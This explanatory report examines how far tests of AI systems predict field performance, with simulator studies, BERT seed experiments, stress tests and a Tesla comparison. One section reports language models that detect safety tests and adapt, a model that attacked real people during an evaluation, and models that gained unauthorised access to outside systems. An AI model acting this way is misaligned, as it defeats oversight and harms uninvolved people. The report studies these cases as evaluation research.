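VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but was unrelated to it when the appearance changed. The policy that came fourth in the simulated appearance test was the best on the real robot, and the one that came second was the worst. So a developer can't validate a simulator once and then trust it under all conditions.

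These correlations are rough. A random ordering of five policies would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. Each real success rate also rests on about 45 runs, which gives a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points, so the real ranking may be wrong in places. And a rank correlation counts all swaps equally, even though swapping two nearly equal policies does little harm. The researchers therefore also found, for each policy, the swap with the largest difference in real success rate, and averaged these differences. The average was 3 percentage points for REALM and nearly 13 for SIMPLER.

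In the same study, REALM, the researchers replaced a banana in turn with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber, and gave the policies a little training on each. The success rates changed, but the policies' ranking stayed the same throughout.

A small amount of extra training on simulated examples raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator was worse than before the extra training at showing which kinds of change cause the most trouble. The extra training also changes the policy slightly, so a tester who uses this method is not scoring exactly the policy that the buyer will receive.

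### From simulated dogfights to a real aircraft

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has taken AI pilots from a simulator into the air. In 2020, an AI agent in its Air Combat Evolution programme beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. In December 2022, four teams loaded their agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme manager as saying that there were no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it does not quantify.

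The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The agents eventually flew against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch them off during the dogfights.

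This is good evidence that learned software can control a fighter in close manoeuvres, but weak evidence that it does so reliably. Even 21 flights without a failure by one unchanged version would rule out only failure rates above about 13 percent, and the software kept changing. An official quoted by the US Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. Such quick updates help the team find and fix faults, but they leave few flights for any single version. The number of changed lines doesn't measure the simulator's error, because engineers change software for many reasons.

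The real flights in December 2022 also used simulated opponents and weapons. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the aircraft doesn't integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The flights therefore tested the agents' control of a real aircraft much more than their ability to find a hidden enemy.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

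A biased simulator can still help to estimate a failure rate if testers measure its bias. In *multi-fidelity testing*, they run many cheap simulated tests, repeat a random sample of them in reality, and use the differences as a correction:

estimated failure rate = average over the simulated runs + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired runs

Suppose the harbour drone fails on 4 percent of 10,000 simulated flights. The testers pick 200 of these flights at random and fly them for real. The drone fails on 14 of the real flights (7 percent), but on only 9 of the same 200 flights in the simulator (4.5 percent). The simulator underestimates the failure rate on these flights by 2.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 percent. This is below the 7 percent from the real flights alone because the drone's simulated failure rate was higher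 on the 200 flights than on the full 10,000, which suggests that the 200 were a little harder than average.

The correction is useful only if the simulated drone tends to fail on the same flights as the real one. If 8 flights failed in both settings, the correction cuts the margin of error from about 3.5 points, using the real flights alone, to 2.6. The testers would have needed some 370 real flights to do as well without the simulator. But if only one flight failed in both settings, the margin grows to about 4.5 points, and the testers would get a more precise estimate from the real flights alone.

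Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this method on a robot arm. They tested how well a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. They tried 60 objects both in reality and in simulation, and up to 700 more only in simulation. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. The 90 percent confidence interval for the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved about a quarter of the real trials. With a second policy and a correlation of 0.59, they saved about a fifth.

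In another test of that second policy, the correlation was about −0.05 and the method saved nothing. The robot did well from the starting positions in that test, and the simulator couldn't predict the small variations that remained. Simulation may therefore be of little help in showing that a very reliable system is even more reliable, since the system's few failures may be the ones the simulator doesn't reproduce.

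Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for the largest possible gain from a closely related method, which also adjusts how much weight the simulator gets. With n paired runs, k further simulated runs, and a correlation of ρ between real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

Here Var(F) is the variance of the real results from one run to the next. When k is much larger than n, the fraction k/(k + n) is close to 1, and the variance of the estimate is about 1 − ρ² times what it would be without the simulator. More simulated runs can't reduce it below that level. A correlation of 0.9 removes about 81 percent of the variance, while a correlation of 0.3 removes only about 9 percent.

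The ρ in this formula is the correlation between real and simulated runs of one system across many situations, while the correlations near 1 in the ranking studies were calculated from the average scores of several systems. A simulator could rank eight policies almost perfectly and still predict poorly which runs of one policy will fail, so testers have to measure ρ separately.

The correction also assumes that the paired runs are drawn at random from the same situations as the simulated runs. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because their real objects were mostly toy kitchen items and their extra simulated objects came from an online library. The method estimates only an average, but Luo and colleagues stress that developers must also examine rare, severe outcomes and known ways of failing.

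### Models that recognise a test

A simulator affects a robot's behaviour by feeding it images or forces that differ from real ones. A language model may also infer from such differences that it is being tested. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, and it is now common. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of its recent models, meaning the most alert to their circumstances.

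Models from more than one company can recognise tests. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A high rate of test recognition doesn't show how much a model's behaviour changes. The model could suspect every time that it was being tested and still act exactly as it would with a customer, a property that cheema calls *evaluation invariance*. Anthropic asks for this property in the document that describes how Claude should behave.

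Anthropic's automated behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring an effect. In 43 percent of them, a judge model concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32, 35 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the choices changed or in which direction.

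Without that estimate, the audits leave a wide range of possible failure rates, as the lack of tests in snow did for the harbour drone. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of audits, none of them among the 43 percent in which awareness shaped a choice. Had it not suspected a test, it could have misbehaved in anywhere from none to all of that 43 percent, so its true failure rate could be anywhere from 2 to 45 percent. The extremes are unlikely, but the 43 percent figure alone can't narrow the range.

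To measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, an experimenter has to keep the task the same and change only whether the model takes it for a test. Comparing audits where the model suspects a test with audits where it doesn't isn't enough, because models may be more suspicious of scenarios that offer a dramatic chance to misbehave, and they would behave differently in those scenarios anyway.

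People usually worry that a model will behave better in a test than in use, but a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation may also do things it would otherwise avoid. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

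The mistaken belief may not have caused the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other companies. At least in this setting, a model's remarks about simulation are a poor guide to how it would act if it didn't make them. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised deserves less weight, because the model may have been trying to pass.

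Sometimes the tester is wrong about the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. A test can therefore have real victims, but we can't tell from these incidents how often a model would do the same if it had correct information about where it was.

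### Tests made from records of use

Developers can make a test more like a mission by building it from past missions. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, record sensor data from real journeys and replay it to new versions of the software, which Luo and colleagues call log-replay simulation. In the simplest form, the new software's output doesn't affect the recording, so if the software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the replayed car doesn't slow down. More elaborate versions recompute the sensor data and the reactions of other road users, which brings back some of the simplifications of an ordinary simulator.

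OpenAI has published work on similar tests for language models. A tester can take a recorded conversation, remove the last answer and have a new model write its own. A real user wrote the request, so it has the typing errors, missing context and odd phrasing of real use. If the tester samples the records at random, the test also roughly matches the past mix of requests, so it helps with the first premise as well as the second.

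Such a test is still limited by the records it uses. An older model wrote the earlier answers in the conversation, and users might have asked the new model different things. Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because if one opens a file that the earlier agent didn't, the recording contains no response and the tester has to invent one. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistencies in invented responses can reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

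### How much a detectable difference can matter

For both simulators and recognisable tests, the accuracy of the best possible classifier at telling test inputs from mission inputs limits how much a fixed system's failure rates can differ between the two settings. The classifier receives a shuffled mix with equal numbers of inputs from each setting and labels each one as test or mission. If the two distributions were identical, no classifier could do better than 50 percent, which is chance. If the best possible classifier is right with probability a, the distributions differ by 2a − 1, which statisticians call the *total variation distance*. This is the share of the probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and the system's failure rates in the two settings can't differ by more than this amount.

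For example, suppose that 90 percent of a chatbot's test requests are neatly written, compared with 30 percent of its real requests. The rest are messy, and the requests are otherwise alike. The best classifier labels neat requests "test" and messy ones "mission". It is right for 90 percent of the test requests and 70 percent of the real ones, so a = 0.8 and the cap is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, or 60 percentage points.

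| Failure rate on neat requests | Failure rate on messy requests | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in missions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| 1% | 6% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 3 points |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | none |

The difference reaches the cap only if the chatbot fails on every messy request and on no neat ones. In general, write P(x) for the probability of an input in missions, Q(x) for its probability in tests, and F(x) for the system's failure rate on it. The difference in failure rates is then

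Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) × F(x)

The positive values of P(x) − Q(x) add up to 2a − 1, and the negative values add up to −(2a − 1). Since F(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum must lie between −(2a − 1) and 2a − 1.

The cap also covers models that recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test only from something in its input. If test and mission inputs were indistinguishable, a locked model would fail equally often on both. The share of tests in which a model suspects it is being tested can't be used as the value of a in the formula, because it leaves out missions. If a model suspected a test in 80 percent of tests and 10 percent of missions, anyone could use its suspicion to guess the setting and would be right 85 percent of the time. The cap would then be at least 70 points. If it also suspected a test in 80 percent of missions, its suspicion wouldn't help anyone tell tests from missions.

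The formula uses the accuracy of the best possible classifier, but testers can measure only the classifiers they have built. If theirs is right 80 percent of the time, a better one might reach 95 percent, which would raise the cap from 60 to 90 points. A classifier's failure to tell the inputs apart is therefore weaker evidence of a low cap than it appears.

A robot's inputs may also leave out the cause of a failure. A simulated bottle and a real one can look identical to the camera, and the gripper can close on both the same way, but only the real one slips. The cap then holds only if x describes everything that affects the outcome, including friction.

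Even a low cap may be too loose for very reliable systems. If the best classifier is right 51 percent of the time, the cap is 2 percentage points, which is twenty times the limit for a buyer who needs a failure rate below 0.1 percent. To lower the cap to 0.1 percentage points, a tester would have to show that no classifier could be right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

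## Systems trained alike that differ in new conditions

Copies of one trained vision system have the same parameters. But if the maker of the harbour drone trains the system separately for each production batch, the parameters will differ between batches, even with the same code and photographs. A test of a drone from one batch is evidence about the other batches only if separate training runs produce models that behave alike. They usually do on data like the training data, but they can differ widely in new conditions.

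### Many solutions to one training problem

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. One of their examples needs no neural network. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infected people, I, grows at the rate

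dI/dt = (β − 1/D) × I

Here β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. A forecaster can work out only the difference β − 1/D from early case counts. That difference is 0.2 if β is 0.3 a day and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 a day and D is 2 days. The number of infected people doubles about every three and a half days in both cases, so early case counts cannot distinguish them. But in the standard model of an epidemic, 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5 percent in the second. The pair of values a fitting program returns can depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the value of D from which it starts its search.

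Neural networks have the same problem, but with millions of parameters instead of two. Training starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in a random order. If many settings give the same low error, these random choices determine which one training reaches. Programmers control the choices with a number called the random seed, and models that differ only in their seeds are in effect units of one family.

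Suppose every ship in the harbour drone's training photographs is moving and leaves a white wake. One training run may produce a model that finds ships mainly by their hulls, and another a model that relies on wakes. Both do equally well on held-out photographs, because those also show moving ships. But the second model misses many ships at the quay, where they have no wake.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data reward a bad cue. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information that the rest of the picture might not, so a model needed it to get the best possible test score. Every well-trained model in the family would therefore rely on the ink and do worse without it. With underspecification, models in the family differ in how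 well they perform in new conditions. Since a good solution scores as well as a bad one on the test, developers may be able to fix the problem without lowering the test score.

### One hundred BERT models

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports the classic experiment. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

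On the standard test, the models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and each pair of models gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of the questions on average. The researchers then used sentence pairs designed to detect whether a model assumes that one sentence implies another whenever the second uses only words from the first. This shortcut fails when the subject and object swap places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The table gives the scores on five kinds of sentence pair for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

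| Kind of sentence | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The researchers counted "contradicts" and "neither" as one answer, so random guessing would score 50 percent here. A model scores zero by applying the shortcut every time, not by guessing. The best models had partly learned to use word order and grammar, but none did so reliably. Almost all the models failed on passive sentences, so this was a shared fault rather than a difference between them.

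McCoy and colleagues think that training can settle on many solutions that fit the training data equally well. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues. If error is pictured as height in a landscape whose coordinates are the parameters, the models that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences lie in one valley and those that relied on the shortcut lie in another. The runs had therefore reached distinct solutions rather than variations of a single one.

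All 100 runs shared one pretrained model, so McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining would add to the variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times, then trained each result 20 times on the sentence task. Standard test scores were again within about a point of each other, but scores on several harder tests varied with the seeds of both the pretraining and the later training.

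### Stress tests on images and medical data

A *stress test* checks a behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure. For one such test, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, all starting from one model pretrained on a huge set of other images. They tested both classifiers on ordinary photographs and on the same photographs with strong artificial damage. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation between copies of the same classifier, in percentage points.

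| Photographs | ResNet-50, average accuracy | Spread | BiT, average accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |

Pixelation made the spread of the ResNet-50 models' scores more than twenty times as large. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 models would be about 11 points apart. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not clearly indicate which models would do better on damaged ones. But the average score fell by 56 points, so a buyer who had tested one model on clean pictures would be misled much more by the change of conditions than by which of the 50 they had chosen.

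Another stress test used ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They differed only in the random starting values of their final training. The training photographs came from several types of camera, and the researchers tested the networks on photographs from a new type. The networks varied more in how well they ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones with the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 test cases, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, and results from small samples vary more by chance. After allowing for this, the researchers found a difference that would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Two of the networks also matched each other in how trustworthy their probabilities were with all the familiar cameras, but differed with the new one. A clinic that changes to a new type of camera could therefore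 find that its network behaves differently from another that passed the same test.

The warning about small samples applies to every comparison between siblings. Two models with the same true error rate can make different mistakes, so a particular test set will contain more of one model's mistakes than the other's by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) measured this effect by training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller BERT, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. The estimated standard deviation of the true error rate, over all the sentences the test set might have contained, was only 0.21 points, so about 93 percent of the variance came from the particular test sentences. For the larger BERT the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variance came from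 real differences between the trained models.

The largest language model in these experiments had 340 million parameters. Current models are far larger and too expensive to train a hundred times for an experiment, so these figures don't measure how much models trained alike would differ today.

### Evidence that siblings often stay together

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found much less variation on data from real applications. They assembled ten datasets in which conditions change as they might in use, for example from one set of hospitals or wildlife cameras to another. They trained each model at least three times. On eight of the datasets, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 points in new conditions and 2.0 points in familiar ones, but the entries in their results table average about 2.2 and 2.1 points if one dataset's correlation scores are treated as percentages.

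The models' average accuracy at recognising tumours still fell from 93.2 percent to 70.3 percent at a new hospital, but the spread between models grew only from 5.2 to 6.4 points. A similar change in a fleet would mostly lower the units' average performance, without making them differ much more from each other.

Koh and colleagues suggest that the spread may have been small because their training sets included several hospitals, cameras or regions, and because they tuned their models on data from conditions that differed from both the training data and the final test. The harbour drone's maker could do something similar by adding photographs of moored ships, which would favour models that rely on hulls.

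The averages exclude two datasets where the score in new conditions covers only a small part of the data. In one of them, on toxic comments, the spread rose from 0.1 to 3.6 points. Koh and colleagues reasonably say that scores for a smaller group vary more anyway. But training may also leave a model's behaviour undetermined for a group with few training examples, so excluding these datasets may make the averages look too reassuring.

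Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether a model's accuracy in familiar conditions predicts its accuracy in new ones. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted one accuracy against the other. For several pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 98.4 percent of the variance for satellite images from later years, and more than 99 percent for several new versions of a well-known set of small photographs. Models usually lost accuracy in the new conditions, but by a predictable amount.

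The lines are straightest after a rescaling that stretches out accuracies near 0 and 100 percent. It uses Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, which turns 84.1 percent into 1 and 97.7 percent into 2. Miller and colleagues show that a simple mathematical model leads to the relation

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

In this model, examples of two classes form two round clouds of points, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. New conditions multiply the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and shift them in a random direction. If α/γ is 0.7, an accuracy of 84.1 percent drops to 75.8 percent, and one of 97.7 percent drops to 91.9 percent. The random shift barely affects accuracy, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to the direction a given classifier uses. The same rescaling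 therefore applies to all the classifiers.

This works only if the change in conditions is unrelated to what each classifier learned. D'Amour and colleagues analysed the opposite case with another simple model. They chose a small change in the inputs to exploit one network's weaknesses. That network's error roughly tripled, while a sibling with the same test error was hardly affected. Siblings thus tend to perform similarly when new conditions make the task harder in a general way, and to differ when the conditions separate cues that always occurred together in training, such as when a moored ship has a hull but no wake.

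Siblings can differ in new conditions even when the line fits almost perfectly, because it is fitted to models of very different quality. If the models' accuracies in new conditions have a standard deviation of 15 points and the line explains 99 percent of the variance, the remaining scatter still has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The line can't explain that scatter among siblings whose test scores are almost equal.

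Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On the tumour images, models that were 95 percent accurate at familiar hospitals were between about 50 percent (chance) and 95 percent accurate at a new one. The variation remained when they averaged ten training runs of each kind of model, so much of it came from differences between kinds of model rather than from random seeds.

### Whether benchmarks flatter the line

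Since 2025, researchers have questioned whether the datasets that produce these lines test the right thing. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks leave out the changes that would expose a model's shortcuts. The line disappears when a dataset meets their conditions for exposing shortcuts. One such condition, according to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the link between a misleading cue and the right answer reverses in the new data or becomes much weaker relative to the noise.

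An example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the condition. If cows usually appear on grass and camels on sand, a model may learn to label any animal on grass a cow. New photographs of cows on grass, perhaps from another country or a worse camera, will not reveal this, and the models that did better on the original photographs will still do better on these. But the models that relied most on the background will do poorly on photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass.

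Test accuracy may forecast field accuracy well where the usual cues stay in place. But a developer can't infer from a line on a public benchmark that a model is free of shortcuts, or that the line will hold in a mission where the cues change. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break old associations.

An average can also hide a reversal within a single dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used an algorithm to search standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. This invented example has two models for reading chest X-rays, both developed at hospital 1.

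| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at hospital 1 | 90% | 94% |
| Hospital 2, 60% of patients | 80% | 76% |
| Hospital 2, other 40% of patients | 90% | 99% |
| Hospital 2, all patients | 84% | 85.2% |

Model B is better at the first hospital and, as the line would predict, better on average at the second, but it is worse for most of the second hospital's patients. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that, among real chest X-ray models, some of the best at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 percent of patients at another. An algorithm that searches enough groups may find some reversals by chance, so it matters that the researchers describe their groups as semantically coherent, meaning that the examples in each group have something recognisable in common.

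Other studies had already found departures from the line. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found that models that do better on familiar data (ID) sometimes do worse on new data (OOD). *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation bends when the proportions of groups in the data change, and bends more when the data contain misleading cues.

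### Testing several siblings for suspected shortcuts

A developer who wants to know how much siblings vary has to train and test several of them. The number needed depends on how common the bad solutions are. If one training run in five produces a drone that relies on wakes, three runs have a 51 percent chance of including none, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. The test also has to include moored ships, because even a hundred siblings would perform alike on photographs of moving ships.

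Choosing the sibling with the best ordinary score doesn't help much. In the paraphrase experiment, the smaller BERT models that scored in the top 15 percent on one set of familiar data beat the rest of the family by an average of only 0.09 points on another. It makes more sense to choose by stress tests and then retest the chosen model on fresh data, since the best of many scores is partly luck. D'Amour and colleagues also warn against relying on an average of all the siblings' answers, which may do worse in new conditions than one carefully chosen model.

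The company can avoid the problem by training one model, testing it and copying it to every batch, though every drone will then share the model's faults.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to build a stress test. Testers can compare results between groups, such as moored and moving ships. They can collect data from somewhere new, such as another harbour. Or they can change one feature of an input, such as by erasing the wake from a photograph, and see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. Erasing the wake is the most direct test of a suspected shortcut, because everything else in the picture stays the same.

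They used this approach on 15 models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, using data from more than 700,000 patients. The models scored nearly the same on the standard test. Doctors diagnose the injury from blood tests, but the hours at which staff order these may have little to do with a patient's kidneys. The researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models' scores then fell and differed more from one another. Two models that differed only in their random seeds each changed many of their decisions, mostly about different patients or at different times.

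In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also removed this shortcut by training a model without the recorded times, and it did as well as the others on the standard test.

Passing one stress test, however, is weak evidence that a model will pass another. Among the 100 larger BERT models, scores on the word-overlap test were almost uncorrelated with scores on tests involving spelling mistakes, negation or numbers. Testers need to know the task well enough to guess which shortcuts a model might have learned, and they will miss some.

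### Estimating error from disagreement

If nobody knows which shortcuts to look for, developers can run several sibling systems on data from the field and count how often they disagree, without needing to know the correct answers. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different seeds. They found that the two disagreed on new images about as often as each was wrong. This is surprising because two models that are each wrong on 10 percent of images could disagree on anywhere from 0 percent (if they make identical mistakes) to 20 percent (if their mistakes never overlap).

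Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the siblings as a group are *calibrated*, meaning that an answer given by a certain share of the siblings is right that same share of the time. For example, suppose the drone's maker trains many siblings and asks them whether each of 1,000 harbour images contains a ship. All the siblings agree on 900 images. On each of the other 100, 80 percent give one answer and 20 percent the other.

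Two siblings picked at random will disagree on a split image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, or on about 32 of the 100 split images, which is 3.2 percent of the total. If the siblings are calibrated, they are right on all 900 images where all siblings agree, and the majority is right on 80 of the 100 split ones. A random sibling then gets 0.2 × 80 = 16 images wrong by siding with a mistaken minority and 0.8 × 20 = 16 wrong by siding with a mistaken majority. Its 32 expected errors equal the expected number of disagreements between two siblings.

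Now suppose that none of the siblings recognises a low, flat barge, and that barges appear in 50 of the 900 images on which they agree. The true number of errors is 32 + 50 = 82, or 8.2 percent, but the siblings still disagree on only 3.2 percent of the images. For any question with two possible answers,

average error = ½ × disagreement + share of cases where both are wrong

When two sibling systems disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. The disagreement rate sets no upper limit on the average error, because it doesn't count cases where both make the same mistake, and siblings that always agree could be wrong every time.

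The BERT and image experiments were not tests of this method, but their published figures allow a check.

| Models | Test data | Average disagreement between two siblings | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard sentence test | 6.9% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary photographs | 16.0% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Objects in unusual settings | 50.9% | 74.1% |
| BiT | Ordinary photographs | 6.4% | 13.8% |
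| BiT | Objects in unusual settings | 25.3% | 48.0% |

Disagreement was lower than the true error in every row, and less than half of it for BERT and for BiT on ordinary photographs. Some of BERT's apparent errors come from wrong labels in the test data, but probably not enough to explain the gap. The gap was even wider on the passive sentences. The BERT models classified only 1 percent of them correctly, so two models could disagree on only about 2 percent, while the true error was 99 percent. Disagreement was still useful as a warning in the image experiments, where it rose sharply along with the error when the photographs became unusual.

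Jiang and colleagues got closer estimates. For siblings trained on the same data, the true error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. They also trained models on one kind of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on another. Error still roughly matched disagreement for most of these changes, but not for pretrained models that went from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs. Even so, the error of pretrained models in these experiments often matched their disagreement more closely than it did for models trained from scratch. This suggests that pretraining may not be to blame for the errors that BERT and BiT siblings share, although those siblings start from the same parameters.

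Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, repeated the work and found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when a developer most needs the estimate. Checking calibration on new data also requires correct labels, which the method was meant to avoid needing.

A related method uses many models and compares their agreement in familiar conditions as well as new ones. According to *Accuracy on the Curve*, a 2022 paper by Baek and colleagues found that when pairs of networks are plotted by how often they agree on familiar data and on new data, the points often lie on a straight line. Plotting this line requires no labels for the new data. If the line for accuracy has the same slope and intercept, a developer can use the agreement line to estimate accuracy in the field from a known test accuracy. But the estimate depends on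 whether accuracy follows a line at all in the new conditions, and networks that make the same mistake still count as agreeing.

To find mistakes the siblings share, someone has to check some of the images on which they agree against the right answers. People tend to send only the disputed cases to an expert, which misses these mistakes. If the drone's maker checks 300 agreed images, chosen at random from a large collection, and finds no errors, the 3/n rule puts the siblings' shared error rate on such images below about 1 percent. If the siblings all get barges wrong as often as in the example, the maker will find about 17 mistakes in the same check.

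## Differences between units of one product

Even when all the harbour drones carry the same trained model, the machines themselves can differ. A simple equation separates these differences from the differences between one machine's runs. Suppose a tester measures the distance at which a drone first recognises a ship. For run j on unit i, the result is

y_ij = μ + u_i + e_ij

μ is the fleet's average under the test conditions, and u_i is the gap between that average and unit i's long-run average. The variance of u_i across the fleet, s_u², measures between-unit variation. The last term, e_ij, is the gap between the result of one run and the unit's average, and its variance, s_r², measures within-unit variation. Many runs on one drone give a precise estimate of μ + u_i, but they can't separate μ from u_i.

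### Sources of variation

Units that share a name may have different software versions or different revisions of a part. *Physical AI* (2026) says that differences in camera placement, fingertip wear, firmware and motor controller settings can all change the link between what a robot observes and how it moves. It concludes that a test validates a configuration, not a model name. In its example of a fleet of robots that open vials, each new release would list the model weights, controller settings, firmware and hardware revisions that belong together. Each robot would keep its own calibration values, because values measured on one robot's camera may be wrong for another's.

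A single unit can also give very different results from one session to the next. *RoboChallenge* (2025), a project that tests AI models on real robots, reports success rates that ranged from 0 to 100 percent with the same task, objects and model. The person running the test was part of the cause, since a tester who has seen where the robot succeeds may keep putting the object there.

A robot's surroundings also affect its behaviour, and this can easily be mistaken for a difference between units. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a robot policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and then, after an unrelated change to the lab, in none of 8 from identical starting positions. If the testers had used one robot before the change and another after it, they might have blamed the second robot. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) ran each task at only one of its robot stations, so its results can't show whether the stations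 differ. At one station, the front camera was also misaligned for all but one of the policies.

### Three Tesla Model 3 cars

Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, looked for differences between cars of the same model on the road. In March 2020 they rented three randomly chosen 2018 Tesla Model 3s from a car-sharing service in North Carolina. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to supervise it. The same person drove all three cars through four tests, repeating each test ten times per car.

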